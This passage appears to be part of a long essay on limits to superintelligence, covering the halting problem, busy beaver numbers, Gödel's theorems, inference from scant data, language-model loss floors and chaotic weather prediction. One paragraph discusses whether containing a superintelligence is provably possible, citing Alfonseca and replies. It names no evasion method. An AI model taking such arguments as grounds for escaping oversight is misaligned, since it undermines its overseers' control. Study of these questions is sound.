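2. Use H to build a program D. Given the text of any program, D asks H whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D stops.
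3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that it wouldn't. If D loops forever, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The halting problem is therefore an undecidable problem, a class of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case.

An algorithm for all the busy beaver numbers would solve the halting problem. It could determine whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by calculating BB(n) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that will never halt. The same method works for programs with an input, because extra states can write the input on the tape first. An upper limit on BB(n) would work just as well. For this reason, as Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the busy beaver numbers grow faster than any sequence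 a computer can calculate.

### From BB(5) to BB(6)

Each busy beaver number is still an ordinary whole number, and people have worked out the first five.

| States | Possible sets of rules | BB(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 |
| 3 | About 17 million | 21 |
| 4 | About 26 billion | 107 |
| 5 | About 6 × 10^13 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | About 2 × 10^17 | Unknown |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record five-state machine in 1989. A laptop can run it to the end in about a second, but nobody had proved that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops until an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished the work in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof, which the proof assistant Coq checked. Many sets of rules differ only in the names of the states or in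 rules that the machine never uses, so the proof had to cover only 181,385,789 machines. Most of those that never stop can be identified because they repeat a pattern, sometimes while moving along the tape. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, and the proofs for the last two machines were translated within two weeks.

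BB(6) is far larger than BB(5). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that one contributor raised its lower bound twice in nine days in June 2025. Let 10↑↑k stand for a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is about 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1)). The innermost tower has about eight tens, and each tower's value is the height of the next. Nobody can run a machine for that many steps, so people prove that it halts by finding patterns that let them skip ahead.

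By 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained unsettled, counting equivalent machines as one, down from 1,094 at the start of July. AI did a good deal of this work. The September issue of *TMBR* names AI solvers as a large factor in that month's progress. The August issue reports that a contributor used Claude that month to settle the last 290 machines in a related problem, which asks how long a four-state machine can run before it uses one of its states for the last time. The answer is 32,779,478 steps.

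Some of the remaining machines may need new mathematics. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, this will almost certainly never happen, but nobody knows how to prove that it won't. Nobody has shown that a proof is impossible either, so a cleverer mathematician or machine might still find one.

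### Gödel's theorem and the limits of set theory

Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Suppose that T is consistent and can prove the basic facts of arithmetic, and that a computer program can list its axioms. Then there is a statement about whole numbers that T can neither prove nor disprove.

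Any system that proves only true statements must leave unsettled whether some machine halts. If it could settle the question for every machine, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found the answer for any given machine. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Gödel's second theorem shows that T cannot, for example, prove its own consistency. This leads to a specific busy beaver number that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot determine. Nearly all of modern mathematics can be derived from ZF. A machine can be built to go through every possible ZF proof and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It runs forever if ZF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a version with only 215 states.

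Suppose ZF could prove that BB(215) equals some number b. ZF can verify any finite calculation, so it could also prove that this machine is still running after b steps. ZF could then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, which it cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every n above 215. Adding the axiom of choice, as mathematicians usually do, makes no difference.

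*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first published machine of this kind, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432. In September 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked AI companies to spend heavily on reducing it. Less than seven weeks later it was 215, after several people had used ChatGPT to find smaller machines and Claude to help formalise the proofs. ZF can determine BB(5), so the smallest n for which it cannot determine BB(n) must be between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

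A stronger system can settle a statement that T leaves open, if only by taking it as an axiom, so Gödel's theorem doesn't show that any particular statement is beyond all proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to every part of mathematics. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it.

Adding axioms lets people prove more, but some questions always remain unsettled. For example, an axiom saying that certain enormous infinite sets, called subtle cardinals, exist makes it possible to prove that ZF is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts. But in February 2026 Matthew House produced a 493-state machine whose behavior the stronger system cannot settle, if that system is consistent. The same limit would apply to a program that kept adding axioms forever, because a computer could list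 every axiom it ever added, and Gödel's theorem would apply to the whole list.

Somebody also has to judge whether a new axiom is true. A superintelligence might be much better at this than people are, but it could not prove the new axiom from the axioms it already accepted.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a program P proves exactly the theorems a human mathematician could establish. Gödel's method produces a statement G that, if P is consistent, is true but that P cannot prove. According to the argument, the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so no program can match a human mathematician.

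The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning proves only that G is true if P is consistent, which P can also prove. To establish G itself, the mathematician has to know that P is consistent. But P would be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, perhaps billions of lines long, and nobody can verify that such a description of themselves is consistent. Feeling certain is not enough, because principles that seem sound can still be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on principles that seemed sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

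Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that what they regard as unassailable after careful thought is sound. He may be right, but the same argument could apply to a machine with an equally good record. People also have blind spots like G, since Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see it is true.

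The reply defeats the argument, but it doesn't prove that people are machines. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that people can never settle. Even if Penrose is right that the brain relies on undiscovered, uncomputable physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too.

### General methods and particular cases

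Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question in certain infinite classes, but a proof may still settle an individual question. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an AI-written proof of the hypothesis appeared in November. The proof therefore shows that Shunia's machine never halts, without requiring a solution to the halting problem.

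The difference also matters for claims about controlling AI. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can guarantee that a superintelligence stays contained, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Fox disputes this and shows that the theorem usually used for such results doesn't apply to every trait a machine might have. Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, a developer needs assurance about only one system and can choose a design that makes a proof easier. Undecidability alone doesn't rule out such a proof, though finding one might be far too difficult in practice.

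A superintelligence could settle many more cases than people can, so there may be a great deal of room to improve on human mathematics. But neither a superintelligence nor people can have a method that settles every case.

### Moore's pinball machine

The same limit appears in theoretical physics. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes an imaginary pinball machine, designed by Cris Moore in 1990, whose ball carries out a computation as it bounces. The digits of the ball's starting position represent the contents of a Turing machine's tape. Some curved bumpers spread neighbouring paths apart, making distant digits matter more, which shifts the tape one way. Bumpers with the opposite curve shift it the other way. The ball leaves the box when the computation halts.

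No algorithm can therefore tell, for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting position, whether the ball will ever leave. This is true even with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of the starting position, whereas forecasts of ordinary chaos fail because of small errors in the known starting state. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result in 2015 for an imaginary quantum material. They showed that no algorithm can always determine, from a description of the material's particles, whether exciting it from its lowest energy state requires some minimum amount of energy.

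Both systems depend on something infinite. Moore's needs a position with infinitely many meaningful digits, and the quantum material needs an infinite grid of particles. A real object has finitely many parts, so in principle someone could list all its configurations and work out what happens to each. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the results profound but thinks they have no implications for humans. Other physicists reply that infinite theories are a close and essential approximation of the real world. Climate scientists, for example, simulate the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can analyse it molecule by molecule.

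Even a finite system can have too many configurations for anyone to list. A system of only 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Predicting such a system depends on finding a shortcut, and some systems have one. With a real pinball machine, though, a player trying to predict the ball's path runs into trouble much sooner, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position to more than a few digits.

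## Physics from three video frames: the limits of learning from little data

Better thinking can partly make up for missing data, because a good reasoner learns more than a poor one from the same observations. Some people expect a superintelligence to work out the laws of nature from very few observations, and the best-known example is a video of a falling apple.

### The falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at the Earth. The flickers deliver one bit per second for about seven weeks, and the 4.2 million bits form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists guess from the first picture that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space. The second rules out the main rival theory, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fourth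 adds very little.

Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading one. It needs three frames because two show only the apple's speed, and the third shows that the speed changes.

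He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 bits could in principle single out one theory among a million, and an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7 million bits, most of them redundant because neighbouring pixels look alike. Even so, the equations of general relativity might fit into a few thousand bits, so the amount of data doesn't refute the claim.

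titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, objects that the frames contain the wrong information. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. Two apples that fall side by side without approaching each other even look like slight evidence against Newton.

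The observer would see things accelerate downwards, but many theories explain this equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have a hidden property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture.

Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. The theory changes Newton's prediction for the apple by roughly one part in a billion, and an observer who didn't know the Earth's mass could attribute even that difference to slightly stronger gravity. The first evidence came from Mercury, whose orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree. titotal illustrated his argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that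 included neither theory of gravity.

### Having an idea and having evidence for it

Much of this dispute comes from treating two achievements as one. Bayes' rule says how data should change the odds between two theories, A and B:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The video therefore provides no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory, however long anyone studies it.

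Thinking of a theory requires imagination and computing power but no particular data. In 1854, Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that Einstein used about sixty years later in general relativity. A superintelligence might write down general relativity, along with countless other theories, without seeing a single frame. titotal allows for this possibility but points out that a monkey with a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that the knowledge matters only if it is useful.

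Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence could think of general relativity, and titotal is right that the frames would give it hardly any reason to believe the theory. They still disagree about how high the theory would rank among its hypotheses. A video contains shadows, colours and reflections, which offer clues about light, and puzzles about light led Einstein to relativity. A mind that expected nature to follow simple, symmetrical laws might take general relativity seriously quite early. But that expectation would be prior knowledge, and three frames of an apple do little to justify it.

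### Information that analysis cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes titotal's point general. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data and Z anything an observer works out from Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the observer's only access to X is through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a noisy line that reverses one report in ten. Each report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. No analysis of the reports can extract more, and nobody can guess the tosses correctly more than 90% of the time. The same limit applies to software that sharpens a blurred number plate. If two plates would have left the same blur, the software can only guess between them from what it knows about plates in general.

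The theorem allows performance well above the human level, because people overlook much of the information in their data. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model that could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do.

When the information in each observation is tiny, only more observations help. Suppose an observer wants to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. By the usual standards, the test should wrongly call a fair coin biased no more than 5% of the time and should detect the biased coin 80% of the time. The number of tosses needed is about

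n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / 0.01² = 19,600.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for the 5% and the 80%. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single toss, and the 0.01 is the gap between the two coins. Because the gap is squared, it takes about 200 tosses to detect a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and about two million to detect one that lands heads 50.1% of the time. A medical trial of a drug that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 51% would need about 78,000 patients, because the rate without the drug is also uncertain.

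Knowing that any bias must be towards heads cuts the number of tosses needed to about 15,500. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough cuts it to between 7,000 and 10,000 on average. Statisticians proved in 1933 and 1948 that no analysis can improve on these two procedures at the same error rates, so a superintelligence that only watched the tosses would need as many.

### Prior knowledge and better experiments

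The observer can do far better with different information. If the coin comes from a factory that makes only fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time, eight tosses are usually enough to tell which kind it is. Calling the coin biased after seven or more heads misclassifies a fair coin 3.5% of the time and correctly identifies a biased one 81% of the time. The observer could also weigh the coin or film how it spins.

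Choosing the right experiment can save even more. Suppose one of a million boxes contains something radioactive, and a detector can check any group of boxes at once. Checking the boxes one by one takes about 500,000 tests on average, while checking half of the remaining boxes each time takes 20.

Physicists use the same principle when they look for situations in which theories disagree. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight, because general relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds and a Newtonian calculation only half as much. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he hung the smaller ones from a rod in a closed case to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody could do such an experiment by accident. A superintelligence might design such experiments far better than people can, but it would still have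 to wait for the results.

### Solomonoff's bound

Yudkowsky's optimism rests on Solomonoff's method of prediction, the weighted average of hypotheses that AIXI also uses. Let p be its probability that the next bit of a sequence is 1, and let q be the true probability. Then

expected total of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process.

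The proof uses the fact that the true process is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2^(−K). The average therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability, so the logarithm of the average's probability falls short of the true value by at most K bits in total. A standard inequality converts this bound into a limit on the squared errors.

If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347, even over an infinite sequence. On average, the ideal predictor will miss the true probability by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times. A webcam frame has 200 times that many bits, so simple worlds need little data.

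But K has to cover everything that shapes the video, including the camera's position, the apple's texture and the light in the room. These details may take far longer to describe than the laws of physics. The bound also applies only to predicting further data, so the predictor never has to choose between theories that forecast the same video. If the true process is random, even perfect knowledge of it does not remove the randomness. An ideal predictor of a fair coin learns to assign heads a 50% probability, but it still guesses about half the tosses wrong.

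### Irreducible error in language models

Irreducible error is the prediction error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same information. It appears explicitly in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's accuracy to its size and training data.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

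A common scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 for their mixture of text. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion values and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 (the terms shown are rounded). Making both the model and the data ten times as large, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, would lower the loss only to 1.81.

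The estimate of E is uncertain because nobody has trained a model whose loss comes close to it. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the same experiments and got 1.82. The difference from the original estimate is about half the gap between that estimate and Chinchilla's loss. E also depends on what the predictor can see. A predictor with a phone directory could give the next digit of a stranger's number, which nobody could guess without one.

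A floor on loss also does not limit how far a model can reduce the mistakes that matter. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model goes from almost never solving such problems to almost always solving them, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than quite small language models, even though people were better than those models at almost everything else.

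### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and believes that most advances in AI come from training better predictors.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in N and D should instead bring a smaller improvement each year.

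One explanation is that better methods or data changed the constants in the formula. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times as efficient. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the steep fall may mostly reflect OpenAI catching up.

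The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which may have distorted the early part of the curve, and that the code sample is small. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Raschka takes the figures as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see them plotted against computing power.

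None of this shows where the floor on loss is. Pachocki expects important new abilities as losses reach 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). At a loss of 0.7, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half. If loss then kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in four and a half years. The fall must slow before then, since no predictor could be certain of every variable name and comment a programmer will write. But the floor could be just below 0.68 or far below it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor as a problem with the measure.

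Ability could also keep rising after the loss stopped falling. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and noted that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

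### Finding laws and fitting data

A model can predict very well without finding the law behind its data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their orbits accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its predicted forces were badly wrong, and the formula that best fit them looked nothing like Newton's law. The formula also changed from one set of solar systems to another.

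The model had far more data than Newton did, so a lack of data doesn't explain this failure. Orbits are close to ellipses, so a model can predict them by continuing the curve, and nothing in the training rewarded it for finding a force. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a neural network to recover Newton's law of gravitation from about 30 years of data on the real solar system, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, which left it much less to discover.

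Models trained only on old texts could test discovery more directly. In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models whose training texts stop at dates such as 1913, two years before Einstein completed general relativity. The models are meant for historical research and are small by current standards, so their failure to discover general relativity would be weak evidence of what a larger model could do. Success would be impressive only if the researchers could rule out later texts in the training data.

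### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed that an "abstraction barrier" prevents systems trained on human concepts from forming new ones. If he is right, more data of the same kind would not help, and AI would remain limited to existing human ideas and combinations of them.

The data-processing inequality gives the claim some support. People observe the world, decide which differences matter and describe them in words. A model trained only on those words cannot recover details that nobody recorded. But a new concept need not contain new information about the world. Newton's idea of universal gravitation organised facts about planets and falling objects that others had already published.

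The AI results of 2026 rule out the strongest reading of the barrier, that models can only repeat what people know. Genewein, Lerchner and colleagues list discoveries that were new to everyone, including faster ways to multiply matrices and a proof that, under the standard Navier-Stokes equations, a fluid pushed by an outside force can develop infinite speeds in a finite time.

A weaker reading is still defensible, because most of these results answer questions that people had already asked, using concepts that people had already defined. None of them obviously introduces an idea as new as curved spacetime was in 1915. But it is hard to say what would count as such an idea. Mathematicians define every new concept using older ones, so if anything built from existing concepts is only a recombination, human mathematicians have never gone beyond recombination either. If new combinations do count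 as new ideas, the methods in some of the AI proofs may already qualify.

The barrier also depends on how a system learns. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from it that were missing from human games, and used them to choose puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying the puzzles, the grandmasters solved similar positions better. AlphaZero had not learned from human concepts, so it doesn't contradict Lerchner's claim. But developers now train language models partly by trial and error on proofs and programs, and could also train them on raw measurements. Such systems would start with human concepts and then learn from data that no person had put into words.

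## Weather forecasts and pinball: the limits set by chaos

A reasoner who knows the laws of a system exactly may still be unable to predict its behavior far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow until detailed prediction fails, and every measurement has some error. A more intelligent reasoner cannot remove that error by thinking better, but it may find ways to do without a long forecast.

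### The pinball calculation

Many pinball tables have three round bumpers near the top, and the ball may bounce between them several times before it falls towards the player. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how many of these bounces anyone could predict. He simplified the table to a flat, frictionless surface with three discs of radius R = 2 cm, at least L = 5 cm apart. The ball moves at constant speed and reflects off a disc as light does off a mirror.

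Suppose two possible paths reach a disc side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge at slightly different points, where its angle differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the next disc they are at least (2L/R) × d, or 5d, apart. After N bounces,

error ≥ 5^N × starting error.

An atom is about 10^−10 metres wide. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disc's radius, so if one path led to the middle of a disc, the other would miss it.

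Heninger says Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width, but for an object as heavy as an 80-gram ball, the principle allows errors of around 10^−17 metres, ten million times smaller. Even that precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces, and the vibrating atoms in the ball and the discs would probably spoil it sooner.

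The general rule is

T = (1/r) × ln(tolerance / starting error),

where T is how long a prediction lasts, r is the rate at which errors grow, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable error. In Heninger's game r is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre allows about three bounces, and an error of one atom's width allows about 12. A millionfold improvement in precision therefore buys fewer than nine extra bounces. Heninger and Johnson describe such returns as logarithmic, because each tenfold improvement adds the same fixed amount, here 1.4 bounces. A superintelligence could build better cameras and launchers, but r depends on the table.

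### Why weather may be worse

The logarithmic rule sets no final limit, since halving the starting error again and again would keep extending the forecast. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his argument. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system 1,000 kilometres across double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors in the eddies soon spoil the forecast of the clouds, which then spoils the forecast of the storm.

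Forecasters who start to observe motions half as large as before gain only the time that errors take to spread up from the new smallest scale. That time shrinks with every halving. If each gain is a fraction q of the one before, then

total gain = first gain × (1 + q + q² + ...) = first gain / (1 − q).

*Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) shows where Lorenz's value of q comes from. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, and E(k) the energy of motions of that size. The only combination of k and E with the units of time is 1/√(k³E). If E is proportional to k^(−5/3), as Lorenz assumed for the atmosphere, this time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the scale doubles k, so each halving extends the forecast by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as much as the one before. Endless halving would therefore add only 2.7 times as much as the first halving,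 and the first ten halvings provide 99% of that total.

The best global forecasting models divide the air into boxes about 10 kilometres wide. Halving that width about 23 times would reach the millimetre scale, at which the air's viscosity smooths out eddies. Errors in the smallest eddies double within seconds, so measuring those eddies more precisely would add almost nothing to the forecast.

The result depends on how quickly energy falls off at small scales. If E falls as k^(−3), the formula makes each gain equal to the last, so the total has no limit. Leung and colleagues nevertheless found signs of a finite limit when they simulated such a flow. They also addressed a theorem that seems to contradict Lorenz. It proves that forecasts of a two-dimensional viscous fluid can last arbitrarily long if the starting error is small enough. They argue that when energy falls off more slowly than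 k^(−3), the theorem helps only forecasters who can resolve the tiny motions that viscosity damps, which is practically impossible. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the equations for three-dimensional fluids.

Lorenz's popular image of a butterfly in Brazil setting off a tornado in Texas is probably false. In "Butterfly effects", a letter in *Physics Today*, Roger Pielke and two colleagues argue that friction between molecules would damp out the flap of a wing long before it could affect a storm. They do accept the broader claim that weather is sensitive to its starting state.

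### The two-week limit

The two-week limit is older than Lorenz's argument. In 1966 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. The estimate relied on one of the first global weather models, in which errors doubled every five days. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller recalls plotting the difference between two nearly identical simulations and showing Charney that it stopped growing after about three weeks.

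An error that doubles every five days grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. By the logarithmic rule, starting data twice as good would have extended Charney's limit by five days, so two weeks was not a fixed limit. Later estimates are still not much longer, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) collects several of them.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Limit |
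|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Early global model | About two weeks |
| 1969 | Lorenz's model of interacting scales | Slightly over two weeks |
| 2015 | Averages of many forecasts | About 23 days |
| 2018–2020 | Pairs of nearly identical runs of detailed physics models | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| 2019 | Modern models with a tenth of today's starting error | About 15 days in the middle latitudes |

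Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather now reach about ten days. Under the 2019 estimate, a tenfold improvement in starting data would add at most five more, which corresponds to errors that double every day and a half. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods used for the estimate, and Zhang and colleagues answered them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

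### Forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They started GraphCast from the reconstructed state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with what had happened. They then traced the errors back through the neural network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced them, made those changes and ran the forecast again. After many rounds with a two-day forecast, they lengthened it three days at a time.

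They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, the average error was 86% lower than without the changes, and even the least successful case improved by 77%. For 61 of the dates, they extended the process to 32 days. Those forecasts showed statistically detectable skill for 33 days and met the usual standard of practical usefulness for 27.5.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the changes to the starting state were calculated from the weather of the following weeks. It is as if someone filmed a pinball's path and then worked out which launch would have produced it. The difference between two nearly identical GraphCast runs doubles about once a day, so a small enough difference grows roughly a billionfold in 30 days. No weather station can measure the starting values as finely as a search can adjust them when the outcome is already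 known. Ordinary 32-bit numbers were not precise enough for the longest forecasts, so Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers.

A second problem with hindsight is that some of the changes may correct real mistakes in the starting state, while others only cancel out GraphCast's own faults. To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62%. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to GraphCast. An earlier test on a single heatwave had suggested that the improvement carried over almost fully, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

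However, the 21% may understate the real correction. Pangu-Weather starts from one snapshot of the atmosphere and GraphCast from two, so Pangu-Weather received only half of the improved data. It also does not use vertical winds or rainfall, and Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the data to its finer grid. The average change also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. But that average change is the only part a forecaster could apply in advance, and by itself it reduced GraphCast's error by just 1% to 2%.

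Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for a month or more, because small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. Their version of GraphCast has a grid of about 100 kilometres and contains no clouds or small eddies, so the experiment cannot test that inference directly.

### The missing butterfly effect

In a detailed physics model, a very small starting error grows fastest at first, because it spreads through small, fast air motions. AI weather models mostly lack this behaviour, although they forecast at least as well as physics models on many measures. When Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the starting error a thousandfold in 2023, the error grew very rapidly in a physics model and hardly at all in Pangu-Weather.

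Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which record the atmosphere on a coarse grid and at intervals of hours. They tested the idea on a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the rapid errors that come with tracking each of them.

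Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the steps get shorter, errors grow in a way that is closer to a physics model, but useful skill drops from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simple equations, because the one-hour version reuses its own output as input 24 times as often as the 24-hour version, and each step adds some error of its own.

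The most surprising evidence comes from AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to run backwards. A physics model run in reverse fails almost at once, because friction has destroyed information about the past and small errors grow rapidly. Their AI model recovered past weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. Apparently it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

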